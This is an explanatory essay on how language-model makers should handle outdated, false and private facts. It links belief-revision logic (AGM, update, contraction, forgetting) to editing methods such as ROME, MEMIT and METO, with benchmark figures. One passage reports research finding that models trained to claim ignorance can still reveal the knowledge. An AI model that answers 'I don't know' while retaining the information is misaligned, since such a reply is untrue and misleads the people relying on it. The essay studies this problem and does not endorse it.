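# Outdated, false and private facts: what a language model should say after each is withdrawn

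## Three reasons to make a model forget, and the answer each calls for

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its maker trains it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, after which it can answer questions about presidents, medicines and private people without looking anything up. The maker will later want to withdraw some of those answers, and what a good answer looks like afterwards depends on the reason for the withdrawal.

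Take three requests that might reach a maker in the same week. A user complains that the model still names Joe Biden as president of the United States, although Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. A doctor points out that the model recommends a herbal extract against migraine on the strength of a 2019 trial, which the journal retracted in 2024 because the authors had made up their data. And Marta Lindqvist, a piano teacher in Leeds, writes that strangers can get her mobile number by asking the chatbot for it. (Lindqvist, the extract and the trial are invented.)

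Biden's presidency is an outdated fact, a statement that was true for a period but no longer is. The migraine claim is a false fact, an awkward name for a statement that the model or its sources asserted but that was never true. A retraction removes evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false, so this example assumes that later trials also found the extract useless. Lindqvist's number is a private fact, a statement about a person, usually true, that the model should not be able to supply.

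Her complaint is plausible. Gizmodo (2026), following up an article by Eileen Guo in MIT Technology Review, described a software developer in Israel who started getting customer service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number.

Developers and researchers often group all three requests together. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* lets people object to personal information that is "inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant, or no longer appropriate", and the remedy in every case is that the information stops appearing in ChatGPT's responses. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), which presents a method for removing knowledge from models, lists biased, private and outdated information together. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies, defines "knowledge unlearning" as dismissing outdated or incorrect information, then ties it to the right to be forgotten, which is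 mostly about information that is neither. The grouping makes some sense as engineering, since every request involves changing the output of a finished model, but it doesn't help decide what the new output should be.

### How a model holds a fact

During training, the model receives a stretch of text such as "The capital of France is" and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The training program compares these probabilities with the piece that actually follows, "Paris", and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) slightly to make "Paris" more likely. It repeats this across the whole collection of text. Eventually the weights make "Paris" the probable continuation, and also the probable answer to many differently worded questions, without anyone having entered the fact in a table.

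Much of this factual association is stored in the network's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares their wiring to a switchboard. When the features for "Michael" and "Jordan" are both active, the layer adds what training has linked to that pair. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, describe the same layers roughly as a store of keys and values.

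Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital-of, Paris) or (United States, president, Biden). They can add a date, and should when the fact can change, as with the president. The triple is only the researchers' notation. The model contains no row that corresponds to it, so its maker cannot simply look up Lindqvist's number and delete it.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested how far the comparison with a database holds. They followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B and tested each fact in six formats, including an open question, a gap to fill, a multiple-choice question and a statement to verify. If the model used one store for every format, a fact it could retrieve in one format should also have been retrievable in any other format it had already mastered. In 47.9% of the testable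 cases, the fact was not retrievable in the other format by the expected point in training. They also looked for parts of a network that serve one fact in one format. For facts about countries' official languages in the older OLMo-2-7B, switching off such parts cut accuracy in the chosen format by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts, changed by at most 8%. An engineer who stops the model from answering "What is Marta Lindqvist's number?" may therefore leave it able to pick the number from a list of four.

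Models can also retrieve the same fact through different sets of layers. Text passes through a model's layers in sequence, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B and 36 in Qwen3 8B. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, took 2,000 factual prompts for each of these two models and searched for sets of layers that produced the right answer but failed if any one layer was removed. The sets averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen. In 80.1% of cases for Llama and 82.7% for Qwen, they found a second, deeper set that produced the same answer. They concede that it is unclear whether the models use these backup routes in ordinary operation, but the existence of the routes is enough to cause a problem for deletion.

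In contrast, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B whose suppression wipes out recall about one entity and leaves other entities intact, though the effect varied across model families. Such a neuron looks like the record that the other two studies could not find, but it corresponds to an entity rather than a single triple. If Lindqvist had one, suppressing it would presumably remove the piano lessons along with the phone number.

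A model also has a training cutoff, the date up to which its training text runs, and its weights contain nothing about later events unless the maker trains it further. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives June 2026 as the cutoff of a model that the company released on 1 September 2026, so the model was already about two months out of date at release. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can run a few months past the stated cutoff, for instance because makers collect user feedback after that date. A model's own answer about its cutoff is less reliable than the stated date. For Claude 3 Opus, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a cutoff of August 2023 according to Anthropic and 2021 according to the model, and its tests found breaks in the model's knowledge in April and August 2023.

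### Two techniques, and what a request leaves out

Knowledge editing changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact and otherwise behaves as before. An engineer typically supplies a prompt, such as "The president of the United States is", and the desired answer, such as "Donald Trump". The method then adjusts the weights until the model produces that answer.

Machine unlearning in the strict sense means making a trained model match one that was never trained on certain data, but people also use the term loosely for any method meant to make a model forget.

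Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that the loose sense of "unlearning" has taken over, with researchers now using the word for overwriting an answer and for training a model to reply "I don't know", neither of which guarantees that the influence of the data has gone. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, also count unlearning as a use of editing. They list three applications of editing, which are keeping up with a changing world (the president), unlearning sensitive information (Lindqvist) and fixing factual mistakes (the extract).

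One edit request that Hase and colleagues discuss is to make a model complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London". They object that such requests come without a source, evidence or any other context. The most important omission here is whether somebody moved the tower from Seattle or it was in London all along, because the two readings give different answers to questions about the tower's past.

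Often there is no new answer to write in. Hase and colleagues ask where the British prime minister would live if no longer at 10 Downing Street. There are several options and little reason to prefer one. The president's case is easy in this respect because Trump replaces Biden in the triple. But the doctor can't name another extract that does prevent migraine, and any number an engineer substituted for Lindqvist's would be made up and might belong to someone else.

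### Four questions

Before changing the model, its maker needs to settle the target behaviour, which is how the model should answer a set of test questions after the change. Four questions are enough to distinguish the three kinds of fact. For the president, they are "Who is the president?", "Who was the president in 2023?", "Is it true that Joe Biden is president?" and "Did anyone ever say that he was?" The first is an undated question, meaning that it names no time, and the model should give the current answer. The table gives the right answers as of December 2026.

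| Question | Outdated fact: "Joe Biden is president" | False fact: "The extract prevents migraine" | Private fact: "Marta Lindqvist's number is …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the case now? | Donald Trump is president. | The extract does not prevent migraine. | I don't know. |
| What was the case then? | In 2023, Joe Biden was. | It did not prevent migraine in 2020 either. | I don't know. |
| Is the old statement true? | It was true until 20 January 2025. | No, and it never was. | I don't know. |
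| Did anyone ever say so? | Yes, and correctly at the time. | Yes, in a 2019 trial that the journal later retracted. | I don't know. |

An answer that suits one kind of fact can mislead when used for another. Saying "that was true until 2024" about the extract implies to a patient that it used to work. Saying "that is false, and it never was true" about Biden denies that he was ever president. "I don't know" is a poor answer in both cases. It gives the voter no information, and it leaves the patient, who may well have read about the 2019 trial elsewhere, without the one fact that would help, which is that the journal withdrew it.

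Lindqvist's column has the strictest answers, because an answer that would be careful and honest for an outdated or false fact would cause the harm she wrote in about. "That was her number until March" reveals an old number, and perhaps a way of finding the new one. Saying "That is false" of her real number is a lie, and it also helps identify the number if the model answers "I don't know" to every wrong guess. Even the last row needs care, since "yes, a parents' newsletter printed it" directs the stranger to the newsletter.

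The opening question tests little on its own. A correct edit would pass it, but so would one that replaced Biden with Trump in every context, including 2023. The past-tense question distinguishes the two edits. It also separates the outdated fact from the false one, because only the outdated fact has different correct answers for the past and the present.

A statement can belong to more than one kind. If Lindqvist changes her number, the old one is both outdated and private. In such cases the model should presumably treat the statement as private, since reporting the old number, even with accurate dates, would disclose what she asked the maker to withhold.

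### Where this could go wrong

The table suggests that, after a withdrawal, a model should answer "that was true until then" for an outdated fact, "that is false" for a false fact, and "I don't know" for a private fact. This thesis might fail in at least three cases.

An outdated fact may not need to be forgotten, because a triple with dates added, such as (United States, president, Biden, 2021 to 2025), stays true. On this view, the maker should add the newer fact and today's date to the model and remove nothing. But supplying the date does not reliably work. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured which year a model treats as current in two ways, by asking for the year and by finding the year at which the model switches from "was" to "is" or "will" after the words "In [year] there". Stating a different year in the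 model's instructions changed the declared year in 94.6% of trials and the year implied by the verbs in 1.7%. So a model can state the new date correctly and still write as if it were the old one. That doesn't show that anything has to be erased, but adding a fact may not be enough to change the old answer.

One standard could cover every deletion, but it might not give the answers in the table. The forget set is the data whose influence has to go, and the retain set is all the rest. The standard is the retrained reference, the model that would have resulted from training on the retain set alone. If the forget set contains every page with Lindqvist's number, whatever this model answers about her counts as right, and nobody has to compose an answer. But the retrained reference might make up a number instead of saying "I don't know". For the extract, the answer depends on what goes into the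 forget set. If that includes the trial and all the commentary on it, the model can no longer report that anyone made the claim. Yoon and colleagues reserve the word "unlearning" for applying this standard to a precisely specified set of training data, and treat other kinds of forgetting as different problems.

The last doubt is whether "I don't know" is honest. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du et al., 2026) found that a model trained to say this about a subject can still do well on multiple-choice questions about it, and calls what remains "masked knowledge". If Lindqvist's number is still in the weights in that form, the answer in her column is untrue. Abstaining, which is saying that one does not know, is therefore different from refusing, which is declining to say whether one knows. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for addresses and contact details, and "I don't give out private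 numbers" is honest whatever the weights contain. But if the model refused only requests about people who had complained, each refusal would hint that there was something to find. Refusing requests about everybody avoids the hint, but it also keeps a parent from getting the number of a piano teacher who wants to be called.

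## How logic separates the three kinds: the book and the magazine

Logicians and database researchers encountered the Space Needle problem decades before anyone edited a language model. When a system receives a new sentence that conflicts with its beliefs, which beliefs it should give up depends on whether the world has changed or the old beliefs were wrong all along. It is rarely possible to tell which from the sentence alone.

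Research on this subject began with two papers from 1985. In one, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson asked how a rational agent should change its beliefs. Their theory, known by their initials as AGM, treats those beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on such a set. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence and enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever contradicts it.

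The theory developed in the philosophy of science, where it is reasonable to assume a static world, as Friedman and Halpern (1999) point out in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*. A physicist may change theories, but the laws of physics stay the same during the experiment. The other 1985 paper, by Keller and Winslett, deals with databases, which describe a world that changes. If a clerk enters that Table 7 is in Office 2, and the database has it in Office 1, the natural conclusion is that somebody moved the table.

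Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, explicitly distinguish update from revision. Update changes a knowledge base because the world it describes has changed, as when an employer raises Joe's salary by 5%. Revision incorporates new information about a world that has stayed the same. They argue that AGM's rules need drastic changes to fit update.

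### One sentence, two results

*Compositional Belief Update* (Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier, 2008) works through a well-known example involving a book and a magazine. An agent believes that exactly one of them is on the floor but doesn't know which. The agent then accepts the sentence "the book is on the floor". This may be because somebody reports that the book has been there all along, or because a robot has just put it there.

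| Possible world | Before | The book was there all along | A robot has just put it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the book is on the floor | possible | possible | possible |
| Only the magazine is on the floor | possible | impossible | impossible |
| Both are on the floor | impossible | impossible | possible |
| Neither is on the floor | impossible | impossible | impossible |

The agent uses revision to take in the report that the book is on the floor. If K stands for the old beliefs and p for the new sentence, AGM's rule is that K ∗ p = K + p whenever K does not contradict p. That is, if the new sentence is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds it. The report is compatible here, so the agent still believes that exactly one of the book and the magazine is on the floor, and concludes that the magazine is somewhere else.

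The robot's action calls for update, so the agent takes each possible world separately and works out what the action would have done to it. If only the book was on the floor, the action changes nothing. If only the magazine was, the action could leave both on the floor, or leave the book there and the magazine gone. The first result differs from the starting point in one respect and the second in two, so the agent chooses the first as the closer. The combined results are "only the book" or "both", so the agent knows that the book is on the floor but not whether the magazine is.

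Katsuno and Mendelzon's rule for this is (K₁ or K₂) ⋄ p = (K₁ ⋄ p) or (K₂ ⋄ p), where ⋄ is update. Konieczny's *Dynamics of Beliefs* describes revision as selecting among the worlds the agent already thought possible, and update as changing each of those worlds.

*Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same distinction for removal, using a basket that holds either an apple or a banana. If an agent learns that there never was a banana, it concludes that there is an apple. If it learns instead that somebody has taken out any banana that was there, it can conclude only that the basket holds an apple or nothing.

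Some researchers reject some of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates, the rules that any acceptable update operation is supposed to obey. Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, examined ten update operations from the literature and found that most violate most of the postulates. They largely blame the postulates for this. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues object to the postulate that any consistent update must succeed, because an update from "dead" to "alive" probably should fail. But Herzig and Rifi keep the world-by-world rule, on which the robot's case depends.

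### Matching the operations to the three kinds

The obvious choice is to use update for the outdated fact about the president, revision for the false one about the migraine extract, and contraction for Marta Lindqvist's private number. After contraction, an agent believes neither that the number is hers nor that it isn't, so it can truthfully say "I don't know".

Revision suits the extract well. The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, breaks it into two steps:

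K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ÷ means contraction and ¬ means "not". To accept that the extract is useless, the model first gives up the belief that it is useful, then adds the belief that it is useless. The retraction justifies the first step, and the later trials justify the second.

The Harper identity, after William Harper, goes in the other direction and builds contraction out of revision:

K ÷ p = K ∩ (K ∗ ¬p)

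The agent keeps only what it believes now and would still believe if it learned that p is false. If the model learned that it had Lindqvist's number wrong, it would still believe that she teaches the piano in Leeds, so it keeps that belief and drops the number.

Update fits a change of president less well than the robot example suggests. Because update changes as little as possible, replacing Biden with Trump in a knowledge base leaves Kamala Harris as vice president, unless the knowledge base also contains a rule that links the two offices.

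A bigger difficulty is that neither revision nor update records when a fact was true, because the sentences carry no dates. Creignou, Ktari and Papini (2024), in *Belief Erasure in Propositional Logic*, note that the two operations give the same result when the old beliefs leave only one possible world. A model that is certain who holds every office is in that position, so if it is told that Trump is president, it ends up with the same picture of the present either way. The operations differ in what they assume about the past. Revision assumes that the world hasn't changed, so Trump would have been president in 2023 too, whereas update allows that 2023 was different but doesn't record how. Plain update therefore permits the answer "That was true until 20 January 2025" but can't supply it.

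### Why contraction is a poor model for deletion

Contraction removes a sentence and enough other beliefs that the agent can no longer infer it, which anyone deleting private data should want. Suppose an agent gives up the sentence "Lindqvist's number is N" but also believes that a parents' newsletter printed her number, and that the number in the newsletter was N. It must give up at least one of those beliefs too. Merely stopping a model from answering one direct question does not meet this condition.

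In other respects contraction is too weak. In terms of possible worlds, it adds at least one world in which the statement is false, and the basic AGM postulates require only one. A model contracted in this minimal way could believe that Lindqvist's number is either N or one particular other number. The contraction succeeds by AGM's standard because the model no longer believes that the number is N, but a stranger could still reach Lindqvist by trying both numbers.

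Then there is recovery, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most debated postulate in the field. It requires that an agent who removes a belief and later adds it back regains everything the removal cost:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

Recovery is meant to keep the loss of beliefs as small as possible, and in some cases it seems right. A woman who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it, seems to end up with the beliefs she started with. The standard counterexample concerns Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. The reader then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, even though the only source for that is the novel.

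This requirement would expose private data. Suppose a maker removes even the belief that Lindqvist has a mobile phone. Her number must go too, because it implies that she has a phone. But if adding back the belief that she has a phone must restore the number, the remaining beliefs have to contain, in some form, "if Lindqvist has a mobile phone, her number is N". A stranger who mentions that she has a mobile phone then gets the number.

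Logicians can avoid recovery by keeping a belief base, a list of the beliefs the agent holds in their own right, and deriving everything else from it. If the newsletter page is in the base and the number comes only from that page, deleting the page removes the number and leaves nothing that would bring it back. The retrained reference has much the same structure, with the training text as the base and the model's answers derived from it.

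The drawback is that an agent's current beliefs no longer determine what a deletion will do. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, whereas Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party backs it. When they learn that the party won't back it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her to vote against it. Asking them about the subsidy beforehand would not have revealed this difference. Likewise, a maker who tests a model only before an edit can't predict what the edit will do.

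Rott and Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, an operation that avoids recovery without using a base. Under severe withdrawal, however, no two beliefs are fully independent. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up at least one of these beliefs would mean giving up the other too.

The literature also has an operation called erasure, in which the agent stops being sure of something because the world may have changed. Erasure stands to contraction as update stands to revision, and it is not what a privacy lawyer means by the word. Creignou and colleagues illustrate it with objects A and B, exactly one of which is on a table. Contracting "B is on the table" does nothing, since the agent never believed it. If a robot has gone in to clear B away, erasure keeps both of the old worlds and adds one in which the table is empty. Applied to Lindqvist,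 erasure would mean supposing that she may have changed her phone, but her request to the maker has nothing to do with whether she has.

The operation that logicians call forgetting, which goes back to George Boole in 1854, is a better match. To forget a statement p, an agent writes out its beliefs once with p set to true and once with p set to false, and keeps only the claim that at least one of the two versions is true. In Delgrande and colleagues' example, a knowledge base contains "Alberta is in Canada" and "either Vancouver is in British Columbia or Charlottetown is in Ontario". Forgetting the statement about Alberta leaves only the one about Vancouver and Charlottetown. The result would be the same if the knowledge base had contained "Alberta is not in Canada" instead.

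Lindqvist needs this property because two models that differed only in what they held about her number would be identical after forgetting it. No shortlist would remain, and no questioning could tell the models apart. However, forgetting can remove more than it should. An agent that believes only "a or b" and forgets a is left with nothing about b either. Still, the mapping for private facts should probably use "forgetting" instead of "contraction", and the target answer is still "I don't know".

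### Once every fact carries a date

The strongest objection to the thesis is that a dated fact stays true and so needs no withdrawal. Friedman and Halpern give a formal version of this objection, arguing that revision requires statements whose truth doesn't change, not a static world. "The block is on the table" can stop being true unless it is dated, as in "At time 0 the block is on the table." They took systems that perform Katsuno and Mendelzon's update and replaced every statement with a family of dated ones. The resulting systems met AGM's requirements for revision except for the condition that the agent must be able to rank all possibilities against one another, which several variants of revision also drop. They conclude that much of the difference between revision and update is a difference in language.

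Suppose the agent believes that exactly one of the two, the book or the magazine, was on the floor at noon. Learning that the book was on the floor at noon rules out the magazine at noon, but learning that the book was on the floor at one o'clock, after the robot's visit, rules out nothing about noon. Revision alone now handles both cases, because the dates mark the distinction that the choice of operation marked before. Similarly, "Biden was president from 2021 to 2025" and "Trump has been president since 2025" are compatible, so learning the second is no reason to give up the first.

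This is right but incomplete, and it means that the thesis is too strong if it includes the president among the things to forget. But someone still has to supply the date, and the request about the Space Needle doesn't contain one. Without a date, even a formal system has to assume either a change in the world or an old mistake. In Friedman and Halpern's framework, an agent performs update because of its prior view that unusual events happen as late as possible, so it always explains a surprise by a recent change. An agent with a different prior view could take the same surprise as evidence that it had been wrong for years.

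Dating an outdated fact can also show that part of it was false. A model whose training text ended in 2023 had no end date for Biden's presidency. If it extrapolated that he would still be in office in March 2025, that extrapolation was false and should be revised. The answer "That was true until January 2025" keeps the true part and corrects the false one.

Adding dates changes little for false facts and makes matters worse for private ones. The extract did not prevent migraine in 2020 and still does not in 2026. "Lindqvist's number in 2025 was N" is a problem for her because it will always be true. The objection therefore leaves a thesis with three different answers but only two kinds of removal.

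The objection also depends on the system storing dates. A database can do this, but a language model learns largely from sentences like "President Biden said on Tuesday" and has no separate field for the year. Van Adrichem and colleagues' experiment with verb tenses suggests that simply supplying the date does not turn the model's facts into dated ones.

Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, treats the two operations as even more alike. An agent outside two rooms believes that the lights are either both on or both off. If a camera shows that the light in room B is on, the agent should conclude that the light in A is on too. If instead a robot has walked into B and set off a motion switch, the light in A could be on or off. Bonanno represents both cases in the same formal framework, changing only which world counts as closest to "both off". On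 this account the agent's new beliefs come from conditionals it accepted beforehand, of the form "if the light in B is on, then …", and Bonanno questions whether either operation is really a response to new information. If that is right, the proper result of an edit depends on what the model would have said before the edit, supposing the edit were true.

### Whether a language model has beliefs to change

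A language model may not have settled conditionals of this kind, or even a single set of beliefs. Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with model editing. Some concern how to define the task, some how to build tests for it, and others whether models have editable beliefs in the first place. The last group is the most awkward for anyone borrowing from AGM.

AGM's agent has a single, consistent set of beliefs. A language model is trained to predict text by millions of writers who contradict one another, so it may be closer to a simulator of many agents than to one agent. In that case, it is unclear whose beliefs an edit should change. A model that continues a flat-earther's blog post in the flat-earther's voice may still have learned that the earth is round. Hase and colleagues also consider comparing the model to a database, which has no beliefs of its own and relies on the people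 who maintain it to keep it consistent. They ask whether training has given models any mechanism for updating beliefs, and how an engineer would edit a degree of confidence.

Another of their problems is whether a model should accept every edit, however absurd. In AGM, revision always accepts the new sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision, and describes alternatives in which the agent accepts only sentences it finds credible and otherwise leaves its beliefs unchanged. A model with such a filter would resist an edit that put the Space Needle in London, but it might also resist the one involving the doctor.

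Hase and colleagues built a partly artificial set of facts from Wikidata, a public database, to measure the gap between models and rational agents. For these facts, they could calculate how an ideal reasoner would adjust its probabilities after each edit, and the language model they edited fell short of that standard. Elhelo and colleagues' later results across question formats are also hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has a single set of beliefs. Researchers can now measure how deeply a model holds a claim, as the experiment with oven temperatures will show.

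The logic is still useful, because it was never a description of how minds work. No human believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Levi's reply was that a belief set contains what a person is committed to believing, whether or not they live up to it. A maker can likewise use the theory as a standard for the model's answers. A model that calls the extract useless in one conversation and recommends it in the next fails that standard, whatever its weights contain.

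That reading is enough for the voter and the patient, who need consistent answers, however the model produces them. It doesn't protect Lindqvist enough, because a model could say it doesn't know her number every time someone asked in the ordinary way, yet still pick the right one when a stranger gave it a list of four.

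## A fact that stopped being true: the change of US president in 2025

A language model whose training text ends in 2023 answers "Joe Biden" both to "Who is the president?" and to "Who was the president in 2023?" Since 20 January 2025, only the answer to the undated question has needed to change. The best-known editing methods tend to change both answers, and researchers are still working out how to change only the undated one.

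### How often models give an old answer

Widely used AI assistants sometimes give outdated answers about who holds an office. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed what ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity said about the news. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as pope after he had died and Leo XIV had replaced him, according to RTHK's *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025). One answer to a question from the German broadcaster DW named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took over, and another named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after he had left the post.

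RTHK lists outdated information among the most common problems in the study's 3,000 responses. RNZ (2025) reports that one in five responses had major accuracy problems, but this figure also includes invented details, so it isn't the rate of outdated responses.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, separated outdated answers from invented ones. They put 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs and owners to six small open models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. Each question named a year, as in "Who coaches PSG in 2026?" When the correct person had taken over after a model's cutoff, wrong answers named either a former holder or someone who had never held the post. By their counts, former holders made up 14% of these wrong answers for Qwen2.5-7B and 48% for Gemma-2-9B, with the other four models in between, so all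 six more often named someone who had never held the post. These models are much smaller than those behind the big chatbots, and the proportions may not carry over.

A recent cutoff doesn't solve the problem either. When the right person had taken office before the cutoff, Gemma-2-9B named that person 763 times and somebody from another period 545 times. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar lag in two OLMo-2 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Their training text ran to 2023, but when prompted for the current year, the smaller model gave 2011 on average and the larger one 2016. This may be because the training text covered older years more heavily, since the most common year in its last stage was 2010.

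A model's confidence also doesn't reveal whether its answer is out of date. Elbadry and colleagues tried to detect facts that had changed since the cutoff using existing methods for detecting uncertainty or error. These scored 0.49 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier that they trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.83 to 0.95. Their later tests suggest that the classifier detects how strongly rival names compete while the model retrieves an answer. This could explain how it works even though the models' training text ended before the facts changed.

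The tests used to measure this problem can also go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took questions whose answers can change from five popular benchmarks and checked the official answers against the web in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of those answers were out of date, depending on the benchmark. One benchmark from 2023 still listed China as the world's most populous country. GPT-4o mini gave an up-to-date answer that the benchmark would mark wrong on 17% to 24% of these questions, again depending on the benchmark. The figures are approximate because the automatic web search behind them was right in about 90% of the cases that people checked.

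### How an editor rewrites one fact

Retraining a model after every election would be expensive. Correcting only its sense of the date would not update every undated answer, since a model that knew it was 2026 would still need the new president's name. The date is also hard to change. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained eight models further on text with shifted years, and the year implied by the model's verb tenses moved to the target in only one. When they edited the weights directly, the implied year came within six years of the target, but the year that the models stated hardly moved.

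Most research has therefore gone into changing one fact at a time. The main family of methods is called locate-then-edit, and its best-known members are ROME (2022), MEMIT (2023) and AlphaEdit (2025).

The engineer first has to find where the model retrieves the fact. ROME uses causal tracing for this, which, as Huang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *PRISM Edit* (2026), takes three runs of the model. In the clean run, the engineer enters a prompt such as "The president of the United States is" and records the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes on for each position in the text. In the corrupted run, the engineer adds random noise to "United States", so that the model loses the answer. In the third run the noise stays, but the engineer restores one of the recorded states. The indirect effect of that state is the amount by which it brings the answer back:

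IE = P(correct answer, restored) − P(correct answer, corrupted)

The effect is greatest in fairly early feed-forward layers, at the last piece of the subject, which here is "States".

Next, the engineer works out what the layer should have produced at that position. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *CoME*, set out the calculation that MEMIT uses. If h is the hidden state at "States", the engineer looks for an addition δ such that replacing h with

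z = h + δ

makes the rest of the network answer "Donald Trump". The weights stay fixed at this stage. An optimiser adjusts δ step by step to reduce

−log P(Donald Trump | prompt),

which is large when the model thinks the answer unlikely and falls to zero when the model is certain of it. The optimiser averages this over several versions of the prompt with different text in front, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording.

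Finally, the engineer changes the weights so that the layers produce z by themselves. Each feed-forward layer turns the incoming state into a key k, and a weight matrix W turns the key into a value, Wk. MEMIT adds this matrix to W:

Δ = R K̂ᵀ (C + K̂K̂ᵀ)⁻¹

K̂ contains the keys of the facts to edit, and R is the gap between the values the engineer wants for them and the values W gives now. C equals KKᵀ, where K is a large sample of other keys, standing in for everything else the layer stores. The formula looks arbitrary, but it is the solution to a least-squares problem. It gives the Δ that makes

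‖ΔK̂ − R‖² + ‖ΔK‖²

as small as possible. The first term penalises edited keys that miss their new values, and the second penalises any change to the values of the other keys.

ROME makes this kind of change in one layer, for one fact. MEMIT edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, an open model from 2021. AlphaEdit further restricts Δ to directions that leave the values of the other keys unchanged.

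The optimisation makes "Trump" more likely but does nothing to preserve "Biden" as the answer for 2023. It protects other keys, such as those for France and Microsoft, but a question about the president in 2023 uses the same key as the edit. These models process text from left to right, so the state at each position depends only on the text up to that point. In "Who was the president of the United States in 2023?", the key at "States" is therefore the same whatever year follows. The edited layers supply a value that leads to Trump, so the model answers that Trump was president in 2023.

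### AToKe: learning the new answer and losing the old one

In 2022, Dhingra and colleagues used the TempLAMA dataset to show that language models hold facts tied to particular periods but soon go out of date. A year later, Yin, Jiang and colleagues introduced a benchmark in *History Matters* (2023) for the damage that editing does to such facts. They distinguish correcting an error that came from the training data from updating a fact after the world has changed, which is close to the logicians' distinction between revision and update. They criticize existing editing methods for treating the two alike, and argue that after an update the model should keep the old answer as history.

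The AToKe benchmark consists of 8,820 chains of dated facts from YAGO, a public knowledge base. In one chain, the US head of government is Obama from 2009, Trump from 2017 and Biden from 2021. Each chain starts with the latest fact that GPT-J could recall and ends with an invented future fact, so that newer models still have something to learn. After an edit from Obama to Trump, the questions include who the president is, who was president from 2009 to 2017, and who was president in the previous term.

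The table shows the percentage of GPT-J's answers that were correct after one edit to each chain, with and without METO, a remedy the same researchers propose.

| Editor | Current holder, question gives dates | Past holder, question gives dates | Past holder, question says "previous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.99 | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| ROME with METO | 99.95 | 20.25 | 16.29 |
| MEMIT | 99.66 | 2.22 | 1.21 |
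| MEMIT with METO | 86.40 | 30.31 | 24.32 |

A test that asked only about the current president would have given ROME an almost perfect score. GPT-J could recall the past answers before the edit, at least in some wording, so most of the loss must come from the edit. Repeated edits made the loss worse. When Yin and colleagues made a whole chain of edits and then asked about all the earlier stages, ROME scored 0.26%.

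METO works on top of any editor. The engineer first gets the model's existing answer, then edits in both the old fact and the new one, each with its dates. A further edit teaches the model the dates themselves, so that it completes "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" with "2017 to 2021". This helps with the target answer, "That was true until 20 January 2025", because the model must know when the old fact ended. But even with METO, a model edited with ROME gets four out of five questions about the past wrong, and one edited with MEMIT remembers the past better but scores about 13 points lower on questions about the present.

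### PRISM Edit: one value for both presidents

Huang and colleagues, who released PRISM Edit in July 2026, wanted to know why editing both facts into a model works so badly. An unedited model can often distinguish 2023 from 2025, so they looked for where in the model this happens. They ran causal tracing on Llama 3 8B with 500 dated facts that the model already answered correctly, adding noise to the subject in some runs and to the date in others.

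With noise on the subject, restoring the single output of layer 4's feed-forward part at the end of the subject had the largest effect, raising the probability of the right answer by 0.549 on average. With noise on the date, restoring the same output did almost nothing. The hidden states at the end of the subject were also nearly the same whether the prompt gave an old date or a new one. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was at least 0.97 throughout layers 4 to 8. The early layers therefore retrieve "United States" almost regardless of the year.

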